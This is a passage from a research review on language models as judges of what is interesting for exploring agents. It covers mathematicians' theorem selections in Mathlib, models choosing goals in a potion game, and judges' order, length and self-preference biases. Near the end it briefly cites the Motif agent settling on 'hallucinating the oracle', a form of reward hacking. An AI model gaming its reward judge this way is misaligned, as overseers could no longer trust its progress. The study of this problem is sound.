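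| *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* | 58 questions about documents | 18 specialists | GPT-4o | *r* from 0.16 to 0.60 | *r* = 0.53 at best |

No judge in the table is newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. Newer models might do better, but the games give a reason not to assume so. The human raters also range from workers paid a cent per answer to heads of research groups. None of the studies asked mathematicians to choose among research results.

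In all these studies, the researchers chose the items, whereas an agent's judge helps to choose what the agent encounters next. An agent also acts on the items its judge rates highest, so mistakes at the top of the scale matter most. Suppose an agent picks the best of 20 problems, and both the judge's ratings and people's follow bell curves. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.88, the highest figure for human-written problems, people would rate the agent's choice about 1.6 standard deviations above average. At 0.336, the correlation found for model-written problems, they would rate it about 0.6 standard deviations above average. These estimates assume that the judge's errors are random. A consistent error, such as overrating the flickering screen in the dungeon, could make the agent's choices much less interesting to people.

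Rating studies also don't measure how repetition affects interest. Mishra and colleagues showed each worker either a problem or its variant, never both, so that one wouldn't affect the rating of the other. That is good experimental practice, but someone who has just found the 10th number in a sequence would probably be less interested in finding the 5th. OMNI's judge has to account for this kind of repetition, such as when the agent has just learned to collect two keys and the next task is to collect three.

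Interest can also change once somebody starts work. The people who rated the board games never played them, and Gu and Krenn explain that a high rating means an idea deserves more thought but doesn't commit the scientist to pursuing it. An agent has to decide where to start and also when to stop. To test the second decision, researchers could show people and a model judge the same recording of an agent at work, pause it at intervals, and ask both whether the agent should continue or try something else.

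## Studies comparing a judge with what mathematicians single out

Mathematicians choose among results in their ordinary work, such as when they decide which theorems to state in a paper's introduction or include in a list of famous theorems. In November 2026, Gangloff used thousands of such choices to test a language model as a judge of what is interesting.

### Selections instead of ratings

Giving a rating on request takes almost no effort, and the rater is answering a question the researcher chose. The mathematicians in this study made their selections for their own purposes, before the study existed, and they had limited space in an introduction or a list. Selections are also plentiful, since a library of theorems can supply hundreds of thousands of items, while the study of contest problems used 18 human-written ones.

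Gangloff treats selections as evidence of interest by assuming that people are more likely to single out a result the more it interests them. This is only roughly true. A famous author's theorem attracts more citations than an equally interesting one by an unknown author. Mathematicians name a result after whoever proved it first, even if someone later finds a cleaner version. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and many papers cite dull technical lemmas because their proofs need them. Mathematicians may also leave out a theorem because they haven't noticed it, rather than because they find it boring.

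Selections of theorems cover only part of what interests mathematicians. Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, examined 4,423 uses of the word "interesting" in 5,087 mathematics papers and found that mathematicians apply it to much more than definitions, theorems and proofs.

### The test on Mathlib

Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. Gangloff kept its 237,115 hand-written theorems and recorded three kinds of selection.

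- Contributors marked 3,205 theorems as main results in the notes at the top of each file.
- Curators linked theorems from four lists, including a list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Contributors referred to 1,684 theorems by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

The three groups barely overlap. Of the theorems in either of two groups, only 3% to 10% are in both.

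The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It was given each theorem's statement, with the name removed, and rated how interesting the result was. The prompt defined this as how significant or central working mathematicians would consider the result. The model had to answer immediately with a digit from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark theorem). Gangloff then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The question mixes interest with importance and, at the top of the scale, with fame.

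The alternative to the judge was a weighted sum of 15 computed features, such as the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses and the longest chain of earlier results that the proof depends on. Small language models compute a few of the features, such as how improbable the wording of a statement is. Gangloff fitted the weights to the selections in some files and tested them on others.

The score for each method is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the study of research ideas. Here it is the chance that the method ranks a selected theorem above an unselected one. Suppose a judge gives two selected theorems 7 and 4, and three unselected ones 5, 3 and 1. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order counts, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can get the same AUROC. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same area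 of mathematics and then averaged over the areas.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, from the statement alone | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Longest chain of earlier results, alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All computed features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge and features combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features beat the judge in all three columns, but unlike the judge, they were trained on mathematicians' selections and included information about the proof. When the judge was also given the proof, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named results, and led by 0.045 on curated lists. Without information about the proof, the features scored 0.674 on main results, well below the judge.

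Combining the judge with the features gave a higher score than either alone, even when the judge saw the proof, so each detects something the other misses. The features rate a proof higher when it is long compared with its statement, rests on a deep chain of earlier results and draws on several areas of mathematics. Adding information about how later proofs use a theorem did not improve the predictions, so an agent could apply the features as soon as it has proved a theorem.

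Because only about 1.4% of the theorems are marked as main results, an agent that selects theorems by these scores would still keep many unmarked ones. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, and the agent keeps every theorem that scores above 99% of the unmarked ones. Marked theorems would then make up about 11% of what it keeps using the judge, 13% using the features and 16% using both, roughly ten times the share it would get by picking at random.

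### The judge's knowledge of the canon

The judge's lead was about the same on every curated list, between 0.046 and 0.061. Gangloff argues that if the judge led because it had memorized famous statements, its lead would be largest on lists of landmark theorems and disappear on the undergraduate curriculum. The judge also did slightly worse than the features on named results, which tend to be well known. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks.

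Remembering famous statements differs little from knowing the canon, because a model learns both from the same textbooks. The prompt may also have led the judge to rely on this knowledge, since it put famous theorems at the top of the scale. Either way, the judge uses information about a result's standing among mathematicians. A theorem that an agent has just discovered has no such standing, so the judge may lose this advantage there.

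A test of foresight has the same limitation. Gangloff reconstructed the curated lists as they stood on four dates from January 2024 to July 2025, then tested how well each method predicted which theorems curators would add later. The judge's AUROC was between 0.845 and 0.891, compared with 0.802 to 0.853 for the features. But the additions that the judge ranked highest included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were classics long before anyone put them into Mathlib. The judge was predicting when curators would add established theorems more than it was predicting the future direction of mathematics. Its training data may also have included the lists.

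### New papers and memorised ones

Research papers provide a test with fewer famous theorems. Gangloff extracted about 384,000 results from 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. A result counted as selected if it appeared in the paper's introduction, and the methods had to rank it above other results from the same paper.

Here the judge did better than the features, scoring 0.669 from the statement alone, compared with 0.529 for features of the statement and 0.626 for features of the proof. A program can't measure a proof's dependencies in ordinary papers as it can in Mathlib, because many of them are left unstated. The task is also harder, because the other theorems in a paper are often substantial results too, whereas Mathlib contains a huge number of small lemmas.

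The judge might have memorized these papers' main results during training. To check, Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of all the language models involved. The judge scored 0.702 on these papers, up from 0.674 on older papers in the same categories. Its score should have fallen if it had relied on memory.

This is good evidence that the judge doesn't depend mainly on memorised papers. But the two samples differ in other ways, which could hide a small benefit from memory. The older files, for example, were often incomplete, and Gangloff thinks this is why scores rose on the newer papers. The test is also weak evidence about Mathlib, where many of the selected theorems appear in textbooks.

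The judge could also be responding to writing style. Authors may word the theorems in an introduction for readers who haven't yet seen the paper's definitions, and a model might respond to that wording without assessing the mathematics. Later citations help separate style from mathematical interest, since other people choose what to cite. In 4,244 papers, Gangloff compared results that later papers cited by number with results they did not, and the judge scored 0.591. When the comparison included only results from introductions, the judge and the features together still scored 0.573, so their scores reflect a little more than whether a result comes from the introduction.

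The authors' own choices predicted citations better than the judge did. Predictions based only on whether a result was in the introduction and whether the authors called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma scored 0.625. All these scores are probably too low, because Gangloff had to infer how each paper numbered its results and sometimes matched a citation to the wrong result.

### Definitions and close variants

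Mathlib's contributors marked 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. The judge scored 0.549 at telling these from the rest, hardly better than guessing. The computed features scored 0.609, and measures of later use scored 0.677.

A definition is valuable for the theorems it makes possible, which may not exist yet when the definition is written. Its form is of little help in predicting how much it will be used. For definitions that existed in July 2024, the features did not improve a forecast of later use that already included current use. Gangloff suggests that an agent keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results.

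The other hard case is choosing between versions of the same theorem. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Someone could state this only for *n* = 10, or state the weaker fact that the sum is at least *n*. Both versions are true, but neither belongs in a textbook. An agent that generates conjectures will produce many such near-copies, much as the task list in OMNI contained many numerical variants.

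Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of selected theorems, then kept those another program could prove. This gave 1,467 groups, each containing one original theorem and its variants. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice.

The computed features reached 62%, but Gangloff warns that this figure depends on hindsight. Nearly all the success came from measuring how predictable a statement is from the text just before it in the file. The person who wrote that text knew which theorem was coming and was leading up to it. An agent choosing among its own conjectures has no such text.

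Without these features, and with the trivial variants back in the groups, the formula found the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 34% for the judge and 21% by chance. Even the formula's small remaining gain over chance seems to come from learning how Qwen2.5-32B writes variants. When Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases and removed the features that most directly reveal how a variant was made, the formula ranked the real theorem above a special case only 16% of the time.

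The judge's result is also open to doubt because the same model wrote the variants and then rated them. The version mathematicians kept is not always the most interesting, and a proved generalisation may occasionally be better. But the results give little reason to trust this judge to pick one conjecture from a group of near-copies.

### Shared and personal interest

To measure how far mathematicians agree about what is interesting, Gangloff fitted one set of feature weights to all three kinds of selection in Mathlib, and also allowed each kind its own adjustments. The share of the signal that the common weights keep is

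(AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

For main results, the common weights score 0.758 and the adjusted weights score 0.783. These scores are 0.258 and 0.283 above 0.5, so the common weights achieve 91% of the adjusted weights' margin. The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results.

These percentages describe only the part of interest that the features can predict. If mathematicians disagreed about elegance, the percentages wouldn't reflect it, because no feature measures elegance. Gangloff also fitted the common weights to all three kinds of selection. A harder test is to fit the weights to one kind of selection and use them to predict another. The same formula then gives a share between 73% and 95%, which is lowest when weights fitted to named results are used to predict main results.

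Mathematicians did not seem to select results by different criteria in different areas. Weights fitted separately to algebra, probability and so on predicted selections no better than weights fitted to all areas together, both in Mathlib and across about 30 categories of research papers. The common weights also predicted a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, a separate library with a different logic and community, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 compared with 0.778). They did worse than guessing (0.416) on results with names that don't refer to a person, such as the commutative law. Many of these are elementary laws, which people may name because they need to refer to them often.

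Individual authors have personal tastes. Gangloff split the papers of each of 500 prolific authors into two halves and estimated from each half how that author's weights differed from the common ones. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with only 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's main field. These tastes are stable but have little effect, since allowing for them raised the AUROC by 0.008.

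This seems to conflict with the range of opinions among the Olympiad competitors, whose ratings of what makes a problem interesting covered the whole scale. One explanation is that Mathlib's selections are mostly collective. Maintainers review the notes in each file, and a name lasts only if other people use it, so much individual disagreement may have been averaged out before the data existed. People can also select the same theorem for different reasons. Inglis and Aberdein (2015), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, found that mathematicians' opinions of proofs vary along four separate dimensions (aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision), and that how beautiful they find a proof is almost unrelated to how simple they find it.

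### Asking experts for their reasons

Selections don't show why mathematicians find something interesting, so Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) planned a series of surveys on geometry theorems that ask for reasons, described in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*. The first asks experts to list at least five interesting theorems and five uninteresting ones, with adjectives to explain each choice. The second asks a different group whether particular theorems are interesting, and how much they agree that various characteristics are the reason. The experts range from primary school teachers to university researchers, so their answers may reflect what is good to teach as well as what is good to discover.

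Quaresma and colleagues also proved that no program can determine, for every possible theorem-generating program, whether it produces interesting theorems. They take this as a reason to rely on surveys and rules of thumb. But the proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies to almost any property of what a program produces, so the result doesn't rule out a judge that assesses individual theorems well.

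Quaresma and Graziani published an analysis of survey answers in 2026. According to Gangloff, it identifies six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or educational relevance.

Mathematicians are more likely to single out theorems in Mathlib that rest on a long chain of earlier results, so depth fits their selections. Simplicity fits less well, because when a theorem on a curated list is paired with an unlisted one, the listed theorem has the longer statement about 60% of the time. But the experts may be comparing theorems with other theorems, while most of Mathlib consists of small lemmas that are even simpler.

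Listed theorems even appear to be less surprising than unlisted ones, since their statements get a lower surprise score from a general language model in about 70% of pairs. But this score measures how improbable the wording is, and famous theorems have familiar wording because people repeat them. A geometer may be surprised that a fact is true, however familiar the sentence that states it. An agent that used the model's prediction error as a measure of interest would tend to pass over the theorems that mathematicians list.

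### What a stronger judge could change

Qwen2.5-32B is far behind the leading models of late 2026. Gangloff also tested Llama 3.1 70B, whose rankings correlated with Qwen's at 0.895, but both models date from 2024. For comparison, Gangloff notes that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days in 2026, working largely on its own.

The results on close variants are the most likely to change. Qwen rated each version separately and gave its digit without reasoning first. A newer model could compare the versions directly and work out what each one helps to prove. It might also do better on definitions by trying to develop a theory from them, although even a strong mathematician can't be sure which concepts others will adopt. On Mathlib, where the judge and the features nearly tied, the judge could come out clearly ahead.

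A newer model's higher score on curated lists would be harder to interpret, because the model probably knows more of the canon as well as more mathematics. Researchers would also have to repeat the memory test with papers posted after the new model's release. Greater skill doesn't guarantee a closer match with people, either. In the study of board games, GPT-5 predicted results more accurately than o3, but its predictions were less like people's. A model that can easily prove a theorem might undervalue it, even if the proof took mathematicians decades.

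The findings about shared taste depend much less on the judge, since they come from the computed features and the mathematicians' selections. A stronger judge could still reveal disagreements between mathematicians that the features miss. Researchers could look for these by giving the judge examples of one author's past selections and testing whether it then predicts that author's next choices better than it predicts a colleague's.

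## Experiments on which goals people and models choose

In Gangloff's study, the mathematicians made real choices, but the model only rated theorems. In an experiment that Molinaro and colleagues published in March 2026, people and models each repeatedly chose a goal in a small game, with no instruction about which goals to prefer. The experiment is relevant to OMNI's assumption that models have learned people's sense of what is interesting, though choosing a goal for oneself differs from judging what would interest someone else.

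### The potion game

The human data came from an experiment first reported in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), in which 175 Berkeley students played an online game for course credit. The player is an alchemist with a menu of six potions. Each recipe draws on a set of four ingredients, and the order matters. Four of the potions need two ingredients, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes each, and the other two need all four, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A flask fills if the recipe is right and stays empty otherwise.

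In the first 12 rounds, the game assigns the potions. In the next 144, the player picks a potion and tries a recipe for it. The player then takes a surprise test, making each of the six potions and two new ones four times without learning whether the attempts succeed. Players earn no points or bonus, and nobody tells them to learn all the recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues ran a text version of the game 50 times with each of five models. Four were general models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. The fifth, Centaur, was trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The prompt for each round listed the choices and results of all earlier rounds.

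### What the players chose

Many people kept trying one potion until they had solved it, often testing the ingredients in the order shown on the screen, and then moved on to another. Some who had solved all six made them all again, as if practising. The 2024 study explains these choices partly by latent learning progress, meaning progress that doesn't yet show in the results. For example, someone trying every combination on a lock gets closer with each failure, though their success rate stays at zero. A formula that combined each potion's success rate with the share of its recipes still untried described the players' choices much better than one that used ordinary learning progress.

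The table compares the average player with the average run of each model. The entropy of a player's choices is 0 if they always pick the same potion and 1.79 if they pick all six equally often.

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes, free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes, test on the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
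| Choices of a short potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Same potion as the round before | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People's entropy of 1.67 is equivalent to dividing the rounds evenly among about 5.3 potions, and GPT-5's is equivalent to 1.1 potions. GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one short potion and then made that potion repeatedly, which is why it did so well when it could choose and so badly on the test. Its median test score was 17%, the score of a player who knows one recipe and gets all the others wrong.

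A few people played much as GPT-5 normally did. The 2024 study identified a group of eight who kept returning to a small set of potions they had solved. Their success rate fell from 67% to 46% when the test made them try the other potions.

Claude repeated itself just as often, but usually with a potion it had not solved. In every run, it chose the first potion on the menu most often. Molinaro and colleagues list Claude among the models that preferred easy potions, but menu order alone could explain its choices. The order varied between runs and four of the six potions are short, so a player who always picks the first one would choose a short potion in about two-thirds of runs. Claude chose short potions 62% of the time on average, which is close to that figure and to the human average of 61%. But hardly any individual person chose as Claude did, since most of its runs consisted almost entirely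 of short potions and most of the rest almost entirely of long ones. Qwen tended to choose potions later on the menu, and GPT-5 showed no preference for any position.

According to the paper's abstract, runs of the same model varied little. This is clearest on the test, where the standard deviation of scores was 32 percentage points for people and 3 to 12 for the models. But when choosing freely, GPT-5 and Qwen varied more than people in how often they succeeded, probably because some runs found a recipe much sooner than others.

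Gemini was a partial exception. It chose short potions, repeated its choices and cycled through the menu about as often as people did, though its choices were somewhat less varied. It also learned far more than most people did. But it scored only 9% on the two new potions, about what guessing would give, while people scored 15%. Gemini could have worked out the recipes for the new potions, because they are the two halves of a long recipe it almost always knew.

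### Changing the prompt and the task

Molinaro and colleagues then asked Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen to reason in up to 100 words before each answer. They report that this made little difference to which goals the models chose. That is true of GPT-5, whose entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.04, but Qwen changed more. It repeated the previous potion in 69% of rounds instead of 94%, and its entropy rose to 0.73, equivalent to choosing evenly between about two potions. The prompts did not include the model's reasoning from earlier rounds, so a model that planned to test the recipes in order would have had to reconstruct the plan each time.

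Reasoning seems to help more when a task has a stated aim. Pan and Xie (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models explored less well than people, but the reasoning model o1 did at least as well as people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. Reasoning made the models explore more like people when the payouts were stable, but much less so when the payouts drifted. In both kinds of task, a model can reason about how to reach the stated aim, whereas in the potion game it first has to choose an aim.

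Another prompt told the models to act like undergraduates taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 still repeated its potion in 95% of rounds. It also kept to one goal when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or with invented words such as "dax". With the acrobatic moves, Claude found the right sequence 45% of the time, up from 7%, but was no more likely to switch goals.

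The text prompt left out a line telling people they were welcome to repeat a potion or choose a different one, which might have encouraged them to switch. A later test with GPT-5.4, released in 2026, makes that explanation for the difference less likely. The model played a reconstruction of the original game through a web browser, with the full human instructions. It still repeated the previous potion in 84% of rounds and chose short ones 93% of the time, and its entropy was only 0.30. It found the right recipe in 27% of its free rounds and often repeated wrong ones, though some of this may be due to trouble reading the screen.

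Molinaro and colleagues also used a fishing game from an earlier study, which tests when players give up on a goal. Players fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lose the whole catch if they switch to another animal. The size of the catch available for each animal changes over time, so switching is sometimes the better choice. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. Gemini and Qwen did so about as much as people, and GPT-5 did so more. Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. Centaur switched too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did. Gemini again came closest to people overall, though the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

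### Inventing goals

In these games, players choose from a fixed set of goals, but people often make up their own. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 176 people a list of objects in an imaginary living room and asked them to invent at least three tasks to pass the time. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to do the same. In one version, the model's prompt included a particular participant's personal values and thinking style.

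When GPT-4o was given the participant's values, 74% of the tasks it proposed were mental or artistic, such as writing or playing music. Another 5% involved relaxing or housework, compared with 32% of people's tasks. When the room contained another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's. The model had proposed such tasks 29% of the time without the participant's values, so including the values did not increase the share.

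A separate group of 75 people rated the tasks without knowing which came from the model. They rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel and slightly more fun. The comparison may favour the model, because the raters saw every task that people invented but only the first that GPT-4o produced for each participant. People's second and third ideas may have been weaker. If the result holds, the tasks people find most fun to read about are not the ones they tend to think of themselves. A judge that matches people's ratings could then still lead an agent to pursue goals that few people would set.

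### Choosing a goal and judging interest

The models in these experiments chose or invented goals for themselves, whereas OMNI's judge predicts what people would find interesting for another agent to learn next. Molinaro and colleagues did not ask their models to make that prediction, and GPT-5 might do it well. It could rate an unsolved potion as more interesting than a solved one and still choose the solved one for itself. OMNI's prompt also guards against such repeats by labelling them boring in its examples.

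Some evidence suggests that models can work out what to do and still fail to do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from 2024, on bandit tasks. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, 64% of their actions were still greedy, meaning they chose the best option tried so far. The largest model left about a third of the options untried when it had ten options and 50 turns.

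It is unclear how much this gap matters in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) notes that earlier evidence comes from single decisions with a known right answer, or from comparisons with a reference player that has information the agent lacks. The size of the gap can also depend on how researchers ask. A different paper called *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in general with their choices in specific scenarios. The two matched much more closely when models could decline to state a general preference. When models could also decline to choose in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match disappeared.

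The potion results apply most directly when one model both judges and acts. In Intelligent Go-Explore, GPT-4 picks a state to return to and then explores from there itself. This is much like picking a potion and trying recipes, except that GPT-4's prompt also states a task. A preference for the first item on a menu could affect any judge that chooses from a list, whoever the choice is for. But Claude's low success rate reflects how it searched for recipes, so it is poor evidence about Claude's sense of what is interesting.

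A model's own preferences might also influence what it recommends to others. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then do the one they chose. For the same amount of writing, the models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. A judge that applied this preference to another agent could steer that agent away from dull but necessary practice. However, the study did not test whether models apply their preferences to others, and it had no human comparison. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also warns that attitudes a model expresses in isolation may not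 carry over to the advice it gives people.

The existing potion data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could show a model the first half of one student's game, ask which potion that student would find most interesting next, and compare the answer with what the student chose.

### When matching people is undesirable

Molinaro and colleagues say the danger lies in ignoring how large the difference between human and model goals is and where it matters, not in the difference itself. A researcher who uses models in place of human participants needs them to match people closely, including their mistakes. In the fishing game, the models would have to stick with a poor catch for too long, as people do, which nobody would want from an agent meant to fill nets.

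An agent meant to learn all six recipes would do better to choose potions as Gemini did than as the average student did. Some students were poor examples to copy. The 2024 study identified a group of 39 who switched potions often, without a clear strategy, and got only 27% of the recipes right on the test. But choosing as wide a variety of potions as the average student would still have helped GPT-5, which went into the test knowing little more than one recipe.

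## Known biases of model judges and how an agent amplifies them

Model judges have several biases that would help neither people nor agents. A judge may pick an item because it came first in the prompt, because its description is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. Researchers have measured these biases mostly in judges that compare the quality of chatbot answers. The biases depend more on how items are presented than on what the judge is asked, so they probably affect judgments of interest too, but few experiments have tested how they affect an agent's behaviour.

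### Order

Researchers test for order effects by showing a judge two answers, then showing it the same two in reverse order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this test on 21 judges, the newest from early 2026, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly neutral at 0.004. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.083, so one position won about 58% of the time.

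Asking the same question again doesn't reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, yet both had gaps above 0.10.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass just by noticing that the answers were the same. Order may have more influence when two answers differ a little.

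Asking in both orders can separate the bias from a real preference. In the model that Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, propose, *θ* is how strongly a judge prefers item A and *β* is how strongly it prefers whatever comes first. Leaving ties aside, the natural logarithm of the odds that it picks A is

2*θ* + 2*β* when A comes first, and 2*θ* − 2*β* when A comes second

Suppose a judge prefers exploring a side door to a corridor 90% of the time when the prompt lists the door first, but only 40% of the time when it lists the door second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so the preference *θ* is 0.45 and the order bias *β* is 0.65. Without the bias, the judge would pick the door about 71% of the time. An agent that asked in only one order would either greatly overestimate this preference or conclude that the judge prefers the corridor.

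*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when a judge rates a single item, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores also shifts the score it gives.

An agent that picks from a numbered archive, as Intelligent Go-Explore does, could therefore keep returning to its oldest states. This is an inference, and the closest observation is that Claude habitually chose the first potion on the menu when it was setting its own goals.

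### Length and style

Soumik also padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12).

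Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared. In all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is hard to reconcile with their data, the MT-Bench collection. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons from that collection. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time would have to choose the longer answer in at least 55% of them, which should normally produce a larger correlation.

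Newer models still seem to reward length. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors. Answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of the longer answers may have been better, since this experiment, unlike Soumik's, didn't hold the content constant.

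Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared the same content as plain prose and with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Improved readability doesn't explain most of this preference, since on 30 of the pairs two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

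Motif's Llama 2 judge showed one of these biases: it tended to prefer longer messages. The researchers did not test whether this changed how the agent played. A system that writes and scores its own research ideas would presumably drift towards long, neatly formatted proposals. An agent that reads captions might also favour places with wordy descriptions.

### Preference for a model's own output

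A model that ranks its own answer first may be right to do so. Ansari and colleagues got around this by comparing judges on the same answer. They took the average rank that the other seven judges gave it and subtracted the rank its own model gave it:

bias = average rank from other judges − rank from own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the model favours its own answer. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible 7, and all eight models had a positive bias, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked its answers highest.

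The judges were biased toward their own work even when they were not told who had written what. The bias averaged 1.24 places on a subset of questions with the names hidden, and 1.15 with the names shown. Dropping the list of criteria made no clear difference either. Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' rankings, so the results show that models rank their own work differently from how other models rank it, but not which rankings are closer to expert opinion.

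Model judges may prefer their own output partly because its style is predictable to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open models from 2024, and no judge saw its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Each word or word part in those answers was about twice as probable to the judge as in answers from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found preferences for a model's own output in judges that read images as well as text.

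*UDA* (2025) reports that judges' bias toward their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some judges underrated their own.

For an agent, the risk is greatest when one model both invents the options and chooses among them, as in the AI Scientist. The model probably scores its own ideas too high relative to others'. If all the candidates come from the same model, a uniform bonus doesn't change their ranking, but a preference for predictable text would favour the most typical ideas in the batch, which is a poor way to search for something new. Researchers have observed the bias in judges, but this effect on exploration is inferred.

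### The wording of the question

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges the same items with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each version unchanged, because a judge sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt. They measured the effect of rewording by subtracting the agreement between versions from the agreement between repeats.

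Rewording the instructions reduced consistency most when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions, but only 79.2% of the time under reworded ones. Consistency fell by an average of 18 percentage points across judges, compared with 3 to 6 points on tasks with two possible answers. More than half of the drop disappeared when the researchers reduced the five ratings to two categories, so a long scale seems to be part of the problem. Generative Agents uses an even longer scale, from 1 to 10.

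The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, and its judgments matched each other less often even when the prompt stayed the same. Testing a judge on its own may therefore overstate how consistent it will be inside an agent.

A judge can also be too insensitive to wording. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes earlier research in which reversing the meaning of a criterion often left the verdict unchanged. A designer can check for this by asking the judge which of two rooms is more interesting, then which is more boring, and seeing whether it picks the same room both times.

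A small change in Motif's prompt determined whether the agent looked for the oracle or settled on hallucinating one. Motif calls the latter misalignment by composition.

### Items that divide people

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and four judges, including GPT-4o. All three kinds of score matched the average human ratings less closely on the answers that people disagreed about most.

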